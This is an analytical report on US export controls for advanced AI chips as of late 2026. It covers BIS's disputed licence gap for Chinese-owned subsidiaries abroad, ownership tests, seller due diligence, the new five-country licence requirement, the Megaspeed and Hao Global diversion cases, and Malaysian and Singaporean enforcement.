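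The AI Diffusion Rule changed this in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a worldwide licence requirement to section 742.6 for the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a. Because sales to almost every country would now need a licence, a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was redundant, so BIS removed the 3A090.a chips, and the servers containing them, from section 744.23. That section still covered the weaker chips in 3A090.b.

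Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Section 744.23 no longer covered a Chinese company's subsidiary that wanted B200s in Malaysia, and section 742.6 covered it only through the worldwide requirement that BIS had just told its staff not to enforce. BIS had not yet restored the old wording.

Taken literally, this meant the subsidiary could buy a B200 without BIS objecting, but its supplier still needed a licence to sell it a much weaker chip from 3A090.b. The apparent opening was also limited to certain countries. Sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, had needed a licence since 2023 because of the destination, and BIS continued to enforce that requirement. The requirement did not cover Malaysia, Singapore or Japan.

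### Did the requirement lapse?

BIS maintains that the May 2025 announcement suspended only the Diffusion Rule's new compliance requirements. The requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was older, so BIS considers that it continued to apply under section 742.6, where it had been moved. Trump administration officials also disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

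Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disagrees. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports that he wrote on the day of the guidance that BIS had to issue it because it had decided not to enforce certain controls. On his reading, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought the chips without a licence until then. The same gap would have let such subsidiaries order advanced AI chips from TSMC. Tom's Hardware also reports a claim that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of chips this way.

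Tech Times put the gap at 18 months, but the announcement and the guidance were only about twelve and a half months apart.

BIS's reading better fits what it probably intended. It had spent years trying to keep these chips from Chinese companies, and nothing suggests that it meant to let their subsidiaries buy Blackwells while restricting weaker chips. Some lawyers also think the older requirement came back automatically. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* argues that not enforcing the Diffusion Rule effectively restored the 2023 position.

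But an exporter reading the regulations in August 2025, for example, would not have found that position in them. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. BIS acknowledges that companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' view that there was never a gap.

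The worldwide license requirement was still in section 742.6, and BIS had only promised not to enforce it, so it is also misleading to say that unlicensed purchases had become legal. An agency can withdraw such a promise more easily than it can amend a regulation. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so a seller who supplied a Chinese subsidiary in August 2025 could in principle face a penalty until August 2030. But the seller would have a strong argument that BIS had given no fair warning.

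BIS seems to have expected some sellers to be in this position. It ended the guidance by referring readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which lets companies report their own violations in the hope of a lower penalty.

### The Government Accountability Office's finding

On 12 May 2026, less than three weeks before the guidance, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the press release announcing non-enforcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). That law requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, which BIS had not done.

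The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. If so, the opening McGuire described did not legally exist, because supplying B200s to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia required a licence throughout the year. But so did supplying them to a Malaysian bank with no Chinese owners, and BIS plainly did not expect the bank's supplier to apply for one. Pillsbury's conclusion therefore does little to support BIS's view that Chinese-owned buyers were a special case.

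The finding had little practical effect either. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, although they think its decision added to the confusion. The question became less important in November 2026, when BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule by regulation, but it could still matter in a case about a sale made before then.

### What the guidance changed for sellers

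BIS presented its May 2026 guidance as a clarification, but the requirement it described was stricter for sellers than the one BIS had introduced in 2023. Under section 744.23, a seller broke the rule only if it had knowledge that the buyer was Chinese or had a Chinese ultimate parent. Hogan Lovells points out that section 742.6 has no such condition. Liability under that section is strict, so a seller can be liable without knowing the relevant facts.

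Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 100 B200s to a company in Kuala Lumpur. The server maker checks the company register and asks for a written statement about ownership, but the buyer hides that its parent company is in Shenzhen. Under the 2023 wording, the server maker probably would not have broken the rule. Now, under section 742.6, it could be in violation despite its checks, and BIS could seek a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale. BIS may well be lenient with a seller that checked carefully, and a criminal case would still require a wilful violation.

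The law firms differ slightly on whether strict liability also covers the weaker 3A090.b chips. Hogan Lovells warns that it does. Baker McKenzie places those chips under section 744.23, where BIS left them in 2025 and where knowledge was a condition. Baker McKenzie's reading fits the regulatory history better, though few companies building large AI clusters would choose those chips.

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified on 17 June that the guidance covers any advanced computing item containing a 3A090.a chip, whether the item is listed in 3A090.a, 4A090.a or a related ".z" entry. BIS classifies some servers under the entries for encryption, so without this clarification a seller might have argued that a Chinese subsidiary could buy a server full of B200s without a licence, even though it needed one for the chips themselves.

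The November 2026 rule kept the licence requirement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its new data centre controls as an addition to it. The Diffusion Rule is gone, so a buyer can no longer argue that it needs no licence because that rule isn't enforced.

### Four buyers in Malaysia

The headquarters test is easy to apply to a simple corporate group but much harder for a company with several large shareholders. In November, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips such as B200s going to Malaysia unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

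| Buyer in Malaysia | Did the headquarters test require a licence before 19 November 2026? | Is a licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | Yes, according to BIS | Yes |
| Joint venture, half Chinese and half Malaysian | Disputed | Yes |
| Malaysian company with a 20% Chinese shareholder | Normally no | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a company that moved from Beijing to Singapore | No, if the headquarters really moved | Yes |

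The test still matters for all four. It can affect how BIS judges a licence application, since BIS normally refuses buyers with a Chinese parent. It is also relevant to whether chips bought before November arrived lawfully. If the same companies wanted the chips for Japan, which has no such licence requirement of its own, the test could determine whether their suppliers needed a licence.

**A wholly owned subsidiary** is the clearest case. The word "ultimate" means that a seller has to follow the chain of ownership to the top, even if a holding company in Singapore stands between the Malaysian buyer and its parent in Shenzhen. The parent's place of incorporation doesn't settle the matter. Tencent's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia meets the test because the parent's headquarters are in Shenzhen.

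Lawyers disagree about whether a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company meets the test. Baker McKenzie reports that companies have asked since 2023 whether a business can have more than one ultimate parent company. If it can, the joint venture has a Chinese ultimate parent and meets the test. If it can have only one, someone has to decide which owner that is, perhaps by looking at who appoints the managers or has the deciding vote. The joint venture might also have no ultimate parent, because neither owner controls it alone.

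BIS did not resolve this in its May guidance. It refers at one point to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in the restricted countries, and Baker McKenzie think the plural arguably prolongs the debate. The plural is weak evidence, because a sentence about many entities would naturally mention many parents. Elsewhere in the guidance, BIS wrote "an ultimate parent company", which also fits either reading.

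A joint venture that is 70% Chinese-owned almost certainly has a Chinese parent, unless an unusual agreement gives control to the other side. If ownership is split equally, a cautious seller would assume that one Chinese parent is enough, particularly where the seller could be liable without knowing the facts.

If a company can have two ultimate parents, a joint venture in Malaysia between a Chinese and an American company would count as both Chinese and American. Its American parent would then exempt it from the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but it would probably still need a licence under the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers.

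A Chinese shareholder with 20% of the Malaysian buyer is not normally its parent company, so the buyer would not meet the test on that basis alone. This could change if the shareholder also had the right to appoint most of the directors or held more shares through other companies. The BIS guidance does not set a percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent.

Sellers still have to look into small stakes. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells chip exporters and data centres to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and the other restricted countries as part of complying with the new data-centre control. A 20% stake doesn't create a licence requirement by itself, but a seller that finds one should check who controls the rest.

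Suppose an AI company founded in Beijing moves its headquarters to Singapore and then orders chips for its Malaysian subsidiary. The test is written in the present tense, so it depends on where the company is headquartered at the time of the sale. The company's history and its founders' nationality do not by themselves make it Chinese. But if a company in Beijing still owns it, the move does not change the result, because the ultimate parent is still in China.

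BIS did not define "headquartered" in the guidance, so it is unclear what counts as moving. A company might, for example, register a new parent in Singapore while its chief executive and most of its managers stay in Beijing. When deciding where a company is based for purposes of jurisdiction, American courts look for the place from which its senior officers direct the business. BIS isn't bound to use that test, but it is a sensible guide. Under it, a company would have a good case for being headquartered in Singapore if its senior managers had moved there, even if many of its engineers remained in China, but a poor case if it was still run from Beijing, whatever its registration documents state.

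### The separate 50% rule

Unlike the headquarters test, BIS's "Affiliates Rule" of September 2025 uses a fixed ownership percentage. If companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, another BIS list, own at least 50% of a business, sellers have to treat that business as if BIS had listed it too.

According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, both direct and indirect ownership count, and the stakes of several listed owners are added together. For example, if one listed company owns 30% of a Malaysian business and another owns 25%, the rule applies because they own 55% in total, even though neither stake would reach the threshold alone. BIS also treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that calls for further checks. Inspur's one-third stake in the parent of the server maker Aivres is below the threshold but large enough to attract attention.

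The headquarters test applies to every Chinese company, listed or not, but only to advanced chips. The 50% rule applies only to affiliates of listed companies, but can cover a much wider range of products, depending on the listing. A Malaysian joint venture in which a listed Chinese company owns exactly half would fall under the 50% rule, even if it were unclear who its ultimate parent was.

The 50% rule is not in force. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will take effect again in January 2027.

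The suspension of the 50% rule makes little difference to a wholly owned Chinese subsidiary that wants B200s, because the headquarters test covers it anyway. It matters more for ordinary equipment, because a listed company's subsidiary can currently buy some older chips, network switches and other goods without the licence it would need if the rule returned. Suppliers planning deliveries for early 2027 therefore have to check now whether their buyers have listed owners.

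### Chips that subsidiaries already hold

The May guidance created an immediate problem for data centres that had obtained advanced chips without a licence. If the original sale broke the EAR, just keeping the servers running could violate General Prohibition Ten, which bans knowingly dealing in items involved in a violation.

BIS wrote that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" whose other activities were consistent with the EAR did not have to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips because of the guidance. A qualifying data centre in Malaysia, for example, could keep its servers running and have them repaired.

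It is less clear who qualifies. "Bona fide" means acting in good faith, but Baker McKenzie note that BIS does not define the term and that it could cover several kinds of business. An independent Malaysian company that houses servers for a Chinese subsidiary seems likely to qualify. The subsidiary is a harder case. If it bought the chips because it honestly believed the May 2025 announcement allowed the purchase, refusing relief would defeat much of its purpose, since such companies are the most likely to need it. If the subsidiary knew that BIS expected a licence, it could hardly claim good faith.

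BIS's list of permitted activities also omits buying, selling, financing and transferring an item, all of which General Prohibition Ten includes. It is therefore unclear whether a bank that lends against the servers, or a company that buys the data centre, would be protected. "Disposal" might cover selling the chips, but a sale to another Chinese-owned company would need its own licence.

The relief applies to operators, not to the companies that supplied them, and BIS did not declare the earlier sales lawful. The word "ongoing" also suggests that the relief may not cover chips delivered after 31 May. Baker McKenzie advises operators to reconsider their obligations whenever they take on new clients or add capacity. Rosenbaum and Levitt say BIS gave no date for further guidance.

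The November 2026 rule may have set an end date for the relief for large sites. Suppose a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia bought 1,000 B200s in 2025 and uses them to train models for its parent in Shenzhen. The site provides a Chinese company with 36,000,000 TPP, three times the limit for data centres, so the February 2027 deadline for existing operators applies to it on a natural reading of the rule. The subsidiary could argue that using its own machines isn't the same as providing computing power to a customer, but that argument is weak when the parent receives the finished model.

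### What a subsidiary can lawfully do now

A Chinese subsidiary abroad can still buy advanced chips if its supplier obtains a licence. Approval is unlikely, because the presumption of denial still applies to Chinese-owned buyers abroad, even for H200s.

The supplier could also look for a licence exception, but the ones listed in section 740.2 are narrow. Notified Advanced Computing, an exception BIS created in 2023, covers some weaker data-centre chips and some powerful chips sold for gaming, and can require the seller to notify BIS in advance. It does not cover B200 servers for a data centre.

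A subsidiary in Malaysia can generally order chips below the control thresholds, such as Nvidia's T4, without its supplier needing a licence, provided that neither the buyer nor the intended use falls under another restriction. If the subsidiary's parent is on the Entity List, the return of the 50% rule could block even these purchases.

For recent chips, renting is usually more realistic than buying. A subsidiary needs a licence to buy even one B200, but it can rent up to 333 without one if the operator already has the chips lawfully and stays within its limit for Chinese customers.

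## Buying from distributors, server makers and other intermediaries

A reseller in Kuala Lumpur with B200 servers in stock needs the same licence to sell them to a Chinese company's subsidiary as the manufacturer would. The EAR apply to every reexport and in-country transfer of a controlled chip, however many companies have owned it. Each additional seller also has to find out who its customer is.

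### How the chips reach their users

Nvidia mostly sells its chips to companies that build or resell servers, not to end users. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and Aivres put the chips into complete machines. They sell many of these directly to large cloud companies and others to distributors, which hold stock, give credit and arrange imports. A distributor may then sell to a local reseller that installs the machines for a bank, a university or a small data centre. If the data centre rents the machines out, the final user is its customer, one step further from Nvidia.

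In the year to January 2026, one direct customer provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue (about $48 billion) and another provided 14% (about $30 billion), according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A direct customer is a company that pays Nvidia directly, so it may be a server maker that never runs the chips itself.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is growing faster from other customers than from "hyperscale" customers, the biggest cloud and internet companies. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, while hyperscale revenue rose by about 70% to $60.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The smaller buyers are more likely to use distributors, and there are many more of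 them to check.

### Why Singapore looked like such a large market

Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips are. Singapore accounted for $23.68 billion of its revenue, or about 18%, in the year to January 2025, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. But Nvidia said in its annual report for that year that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments there were less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion of the products billed to Singapore therefore went somewhere else.

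An American cloud company might have its purchasing office in Singapore pay for servers shipped from Taiwan to Texas. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for US-based customers.

Later that year, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. It had previously used the billing location, not the shipping destination as The Energy Mag reports. By shipping destination, Singapore's figure would have been under $3 billion. The year to January 2025 is the last full year with a Singapore figure based on billing. In the following year, the United States accounted for $149.6 billion under the new method, about 69% of revenue, compared with 47% a year earlier under the old one. The increase reflects both growth and the change in method.

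The new method doesn't show where the chips are either. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a reproduced note from Nvidia's accounts, says that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters. If a Taiwanese server maker buys chips for a data centre in Tokyo that rents them to Tencent, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. A large Singapore figure was therefore never good evidence of diversion, and its disappearance doesn't show that diversion has stopped.

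### The licence follows the chip

Export officials look at where a chip is going, who will receive it and what it is for, so the address on the invoice doesn't determine whether a sale is lawful. Suppose B200 servers pass from a Taiwanese manufacturer to a distributor in Singapore, then to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and on to a data centre in Johor. None of the companies has an American or Chinese parent, and the data centre has no Chinese customers.

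| Sale | Legal category | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer to Singapore distributor | Reexport | Normally no | Yes |
| Distributor to Kuala Lumpur reseller | Reexport | Normally no | Yes |
| Reseller to Johor data centre | In-country transfer | Normally no | Yes |
| Reseller to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor instead | In-country transfer | Yes, according to BIS | Yes |

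The last row matters most to a Chinese buyer. The first two sales were lawful without a licence, but that did not make the third lawful, because the headquarters test also applied to the next buyer of the servers.

Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that entry 4A090.a covers servers containing the chips, so building them into servers doesn't avoid the export controls. The controls also apply to second-hand chips, because the EAR contain no general exemption for used goods.

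A licence doesn't automatically extend to others in the supply chain either. If BIS allows Nvidia to supply H200s to one company in Shenzhen, a distributor can't use that licence to supply another company, though it can apply for its own licence.

### What a Chinese buyer can lawfully get

A Chinese company can buy from a distributor if BIS has licensed the sale, a licence exception covers it, or the chip is not controlled. A buyer cannot always tell which of these applies from how powerful the chip seems.

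| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position for a Chinese buyer in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | Needs a licence. BIS reviews sales to China case by case, but normally refuses Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. |
| H20 | About 2,370 | Below the 3A090 limits, but Washington has required a licence since April 2025. |
| L4 | About 1,940 | Needs a licence because of its density. |
| RTX 5090 | About 6,700 | A gaming chip above the limit. Needs a licence unless an exception covers the sale. |
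| RTX 5090D | About 4,750 | A gaming chip just below the limit. |
| T4 | About 1,040 | Below the limits. |

The L4 is a small card for running trained models. Its TPP is well under the main threshold of 4,800, but its chip is only about 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6 TPP per square millimetre, above the limit of 5.92. A distributor that checked only the card's TPP would miss that it exceeds the density limit.

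Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the published limits, but the US government then told the company that it needed a licence anyway. Nvidia made only about $60 million from H20s under the licences it received in August 2025. In November 2026 it announced a halt in licensed shipments to China of Hopper products, which include both the H20 and the H200. A licence for either chip is therefore of little use at the moment to a buyer whose distributor depends on new supplies from Nvidia.

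The relevant exception for powerful gaming chips is Notified Advanced Computing, which was meant for chips like the RTX 5090. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, but this is for 4-bit calculations that skip zeros, so its TPP is based on half that figure (1,676 × 4 = 6,704). The same calculation gives 4,750 for the RTX 5090D, a version for the Chinese market. Nvidia later introduced another Chinese version, the RTX 5090D V2, with less memory and lower memory bandwidth.

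The cards that distributors may sell freely to Chinese companies can run or adapt small models. They lack the fast links between chips that make a rack of B200s useful for training a large model, so they are of little use to a company that wants to build a frontier model.

### What a distributor has to check

The distributor has to check the buyer's ownership first, because it can determine whether a sale needs a licence. This means applying the headquarters test and, for the data-centre requirement in section 744.24, also checking for smaller Chinese stakes.

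BIS's suspended 50% rule would add to this work. Debevoise's *Commerce Department Expands Export-Controls Rules to Foreign Affiliates* (2025) notes that if a seller knows a listed company may own part of its customer, but can't establish whether the stake is below 50%, it would have to seek a licence before going ahead. This duty could return after 10 January 2027, when the current suspension ends. Until then, a distributor that can't work out the stake may still have good reason to stop, particularly if the goods are advanced chips.

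A distributor normally also asks for an end-use statement, in which the buyer says who will use the servers, where and for what, and promises to get any licence US law requires before reselling or moving them. For a data centre, useful details include the site's address, its power supply and the countries where its main tenants are based. The statement is evidence of what the seller knew, but it does not authorise the transaction, and it does little to help the seller if the seller had reason to disbelieve it.

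The EAR contain a standing list of warning signs, to which BIS added the signs for AI chips in its 2025 guidance. Several of the older ones fit the server trade well:

- The customer has little or no business background.
- The product doesn't suit the customer's line of business.
- The customer is reluctant to discuss how it will use the product.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
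- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that only arranges transport.

None of these warning signs proves wrongdoing. An AI company may have no history because it is new, and a large data-centre operator may install its own machines. But once a distributor notices a warning sign, it has to ask about it. If the answer doesn't resolve the concern, BIS advises the distributor to refrain from the sale or submit the facts in a licence application.

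Honest and thorough checks are a good defence under section 744.24, where liability depends on knowledge. Section 742.6 applies regardless of knowledge, so good records mainly help to reduce the penalty. Distributors have to keep these records for five years.

Most distributors in Asia are hard to pursue in American courts, but they depend on American products, so the threat of being put on the Entity List is probably a stronger reason for them to be careful than the threat of a fine.

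### The licence requirement for five countries

Under the November 2026 rule, distributors and anyone else now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, even if no Chinese company is involved. The requirement also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster.

The requirement exists because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the same document, the bureau calls the risk "unacceptable". Four of the countries are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have rented many of their Nvidia chips, though a lawful rental is not diversion. The requirement also applies to buyers with no connection to China, such as a Thai hospital or a Brazilian bank.

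The Secretary of Commerce may add a country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so a distributor in an unlisted country, such as Japan, can't assume that the country will stay off it. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

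#### The exemption for American companies

No licence is needed under the five-country requirement if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States. The exemption is conditional on reports, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file. Stan says the reports are monthly. If a distributor in Singapore sells 1,000 B200s to an American cloud company for a site in Johor, the distributor reports the sale.

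BIS put this requirement in section 742.6, so it appears that a mistake about the buyer can be a violation even if the distributor was not at fault. To use the exemption, a seller in Singapore now has to be sure that its customer is American, whereas before November it mainly had to make sure that the customer was not Chinese. A Delaware subsidiary of a Malaysian company doesn't qualify merely because it is incorporated in the United States, since its headquarters and ultimate parent may be elsewhere.

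The exemption is easier to use when a distributor is filling a customer's order than when it is buying stock. A server maker that ships to a Malaysian distributor for a named American customer can argue that the chips are destined for that customer. If the distributor is only buying stock, the server maker has no American customer to name. An American-owned distributor may be able to import stock by relying on its parent, but it would need a licence to sell a server from that stock to a Malaysian university.

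#### Goods already on their way

BIS allowed a 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit when the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster describes it as conditional and limited to qualifying shipments. Similar clauses in earlier rules have generally covered goods already aboard a carrier under an actual order. If this clause works the same way, a server at sea between Taiwan and Malaysia on 19 November could still be delivered by the 21 December deadline, but a server still in a Taiwanese factory would need a licence to leave, even if a customer had paid for it.

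The grace period covers only the shipment itself. If the buyer is a reseller, its later sale to a local customer is a new in-country transfer and probably needs its own licence. The 90 days that BIS gave data centres with existing Chinese customers don't cover that sale either, because they apply to continuing services under section 744.24.

#### What it means for a local reseller

Suppose the reseller in Kuala Lumpur had 20 B200 servers in its warehouse on 19 November. It can sell them to the Malaysian branch of an American bank if it files the reports, but it needs a licence to sell them to a Malaysian bank, which it would not have needed the day before. The same applies even to a less powerful card such as the L4, unless an exception covers it.

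Waiting for a licence is harder on a small reseller than on a large manufacturer. The reseller has to finance its stock while it waits, and the stock loses value with each new generation of chips. It may also have no staff who have completed a BIS application. Its best customers, the American cloud companies, can buy directly from server makers. More of the trade in these countries will probably pass to large sellers with compliance departments and to American-owned operators. BIS may not mind this, since a few large sellers are easier to supervise, but local companies will wait longer and have fewer sellers to choose from.

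Chinese companies lose more as data-centre tenants than as direct buyers. BIS already required a licence for sales to them, but an independent Malaysian data centre now also needs BIS's approval to add new servers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out access to Nvidia chips (ChinaTechNews.com, *What Is Megaspeed?*, 2026), is the hardest case to classify as lawful or unlawful. Renting out access was an ordinary business before November 2026, and Megaspeed could lawfully have served Chinese customers. But US officials suspect that some of the hardware was moved from where it was supposed to stay.

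The amounts are large but uncertain. According to Mills (2026, *Nvidia Probes Jensen Huang Over China Espionage Claims*), Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, acquired $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. At the roughly $43,000 per chip that Indosat paid for INF's racks, that would buy about 110,000 Blackwell chips, three times as many as ByteDance planned to use at Aolani. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The larger figure may include undelivered orders or purchases by other parts of the group.

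Press reports have named only one user, Alibaba, based on documents Bloomberg reviewed. The documents don't show how much of the hardware Alibaba used. If it trained models on servers that remained in Malaysia, the rental itself was probably lawful at the time.

#### The investigations

The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for possible chip diversion identified suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead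 in a criminal investigation.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that BIS agents suspected Megaspeed of smuggling AI chips into China. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel told the agents by email that Under Secretary Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work. Some officials thought the contact could taint the case, but the sequence of events alone doesn't show that it caused the pause.

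Mills writes that Commerce opened its investigation after inspectors found sealed Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre. This doesn't fit the official timeline, in which the investigation opened in 2024 and the only inspection mentioned was in June 2025. Sealed boxes would also be weak evidence that the equipment was going to China, since equipment waiting to be installed in Malaysia might still be in its packaging.

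If Mills is right, Speedmatrix was still acquiring equipment in February 2026, eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. There could be an innocent explanation, such as earlier orders arriving late. But a manufacturer's blacklist restricts only the manufacturer's sales, unless its distributors also apply the list and recognise the blacklisted company's affiliates.

Singapore has been investigating separately since February 2025. Its inquiry concerns suspected false declarations connected with server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Making such false declarations is an offence under Singapore's own law, and prosecutors there would not have to show that anyone broke the EAR. Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according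 to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

#### What the companies say, and what is proved

Megaspeed denies the press accounts, calling their assertions "not supported by verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026). It hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also said that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has no role in the company.

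US intelligence officials believe that she gathered information for China's Ministry of State Security, but nobody has publicly proved it. Nvidia responded that it had no reason to believe its secrets or American national security had been compromised. That doesn't resolve the export question, because a company's servers can end up in a prohibited country even if its secrets are safe.

So far the authorities have not publicly proved any wrongdoing by Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker found no charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not put the company on its trade blacklist by 10 November, although BIS can add a company without a conviction.

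The outcome should depend mostly on where the servers went. If someone sent any of them on to China without a licence, that was a violation whoever owned Megaspeed, and Alibaba's lawful use of other servers would be no defence. If they all stayed in Malaysian data centres, prosecutors would need some other violation, possibly one based on Megaspeed's ownership. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while the Justice Department calls it Singaporean. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, then on BIS's view of the rules its suppliers would have needed licences even for servers that never left Malaysia.

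### A case that ended in guilty pleas

In another diversion case, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export offences. They admitted to taking part in exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The company did not have the licences it needed to send the chips to China and the other destinations.

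Hao Global could have lawfully bought the same chips and sold them to an American data centre. It could also have applied for a licence to export them to China, though BIS would almost certainly have refused at the time. The crime was knowingly exporting them without a licence. Three months after the pleas, BIS made H200s eligible for case-by-case review, but exporters still need to get a licence before shipping.

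The Department of Justice says it has charged seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. That count doesn't measure convictions, undetected diversion, or how many distributors turned away a customer whose answers didn't make sense.

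## What host countries and China itself require

A Chinese company that rents servers in Johor within the American limit must still obey Malaysian law and China's rules on which data may go abroad. Malaysia and Singapore have mostly policed the export of chips and purchases made by lying to the supplier. Neither has generally barred data centres from serving Chinese customers. China discourages its companies from installing foreign chips at home.

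### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its data centres do not have to disclose their end users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). But since 14 July 2025, its trade ministry has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips (*Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, The Star, 2025).

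The directive behind the announcement is narrower. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause for goods that might support weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Rahmat Lim explains in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, exporters must give 30 days' notice only if they know or suspect such a use. Officials then decide whether to allow the shipment. A company moving surplus servers from Johor to a chatbot developer in Bangkok would need a permit under the announcement, but would not have to give notice on this reading of the directive. Rahmat Lim left open which version officials would enforce. The firm also notes that the directive is not limited to American chips, so it could cover a powerful enough Huawei chip.

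A company that deliberately breaks the rule can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.9 million), roughly the price of one and a half of INF's 32 racks. Individuals can be jailed for up to ten years. The maximum penalties for unintentional breaches are half as high. The Sun reported that the ministry meant the permit to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic items. Exporters of listed goods need a permit whatever the goods are for.

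The permit makes little difference to a Chinese tenant, because its rented servers stay where they are. But an operator that loses its Chinese tenants in February 2027 may need permission from both the Malaysian and US governments to sell the servers to a buyer in another country.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its law follows the lists agreed in multilateral export control regimes, along with UN sanctions, according to Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025). But the advisory warned of action against companies that use "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade controls that apply to them, and encouraged traders to screen their end users. In a later circular, Singapore Customs (2025) asked for fuller descriptions of goods in permit applications, so that officials could better identify what was passing through the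 port.

Singapore's main case concerns Dell and Supermicro servers that went to Singaporean companies and then to Malaysia. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported in July that prosecutors had charged four companies with false representation and that authorities had seized S$56 million (about $44 million) in assets. Prosecutors allege that the buyers lied to the suppliers.

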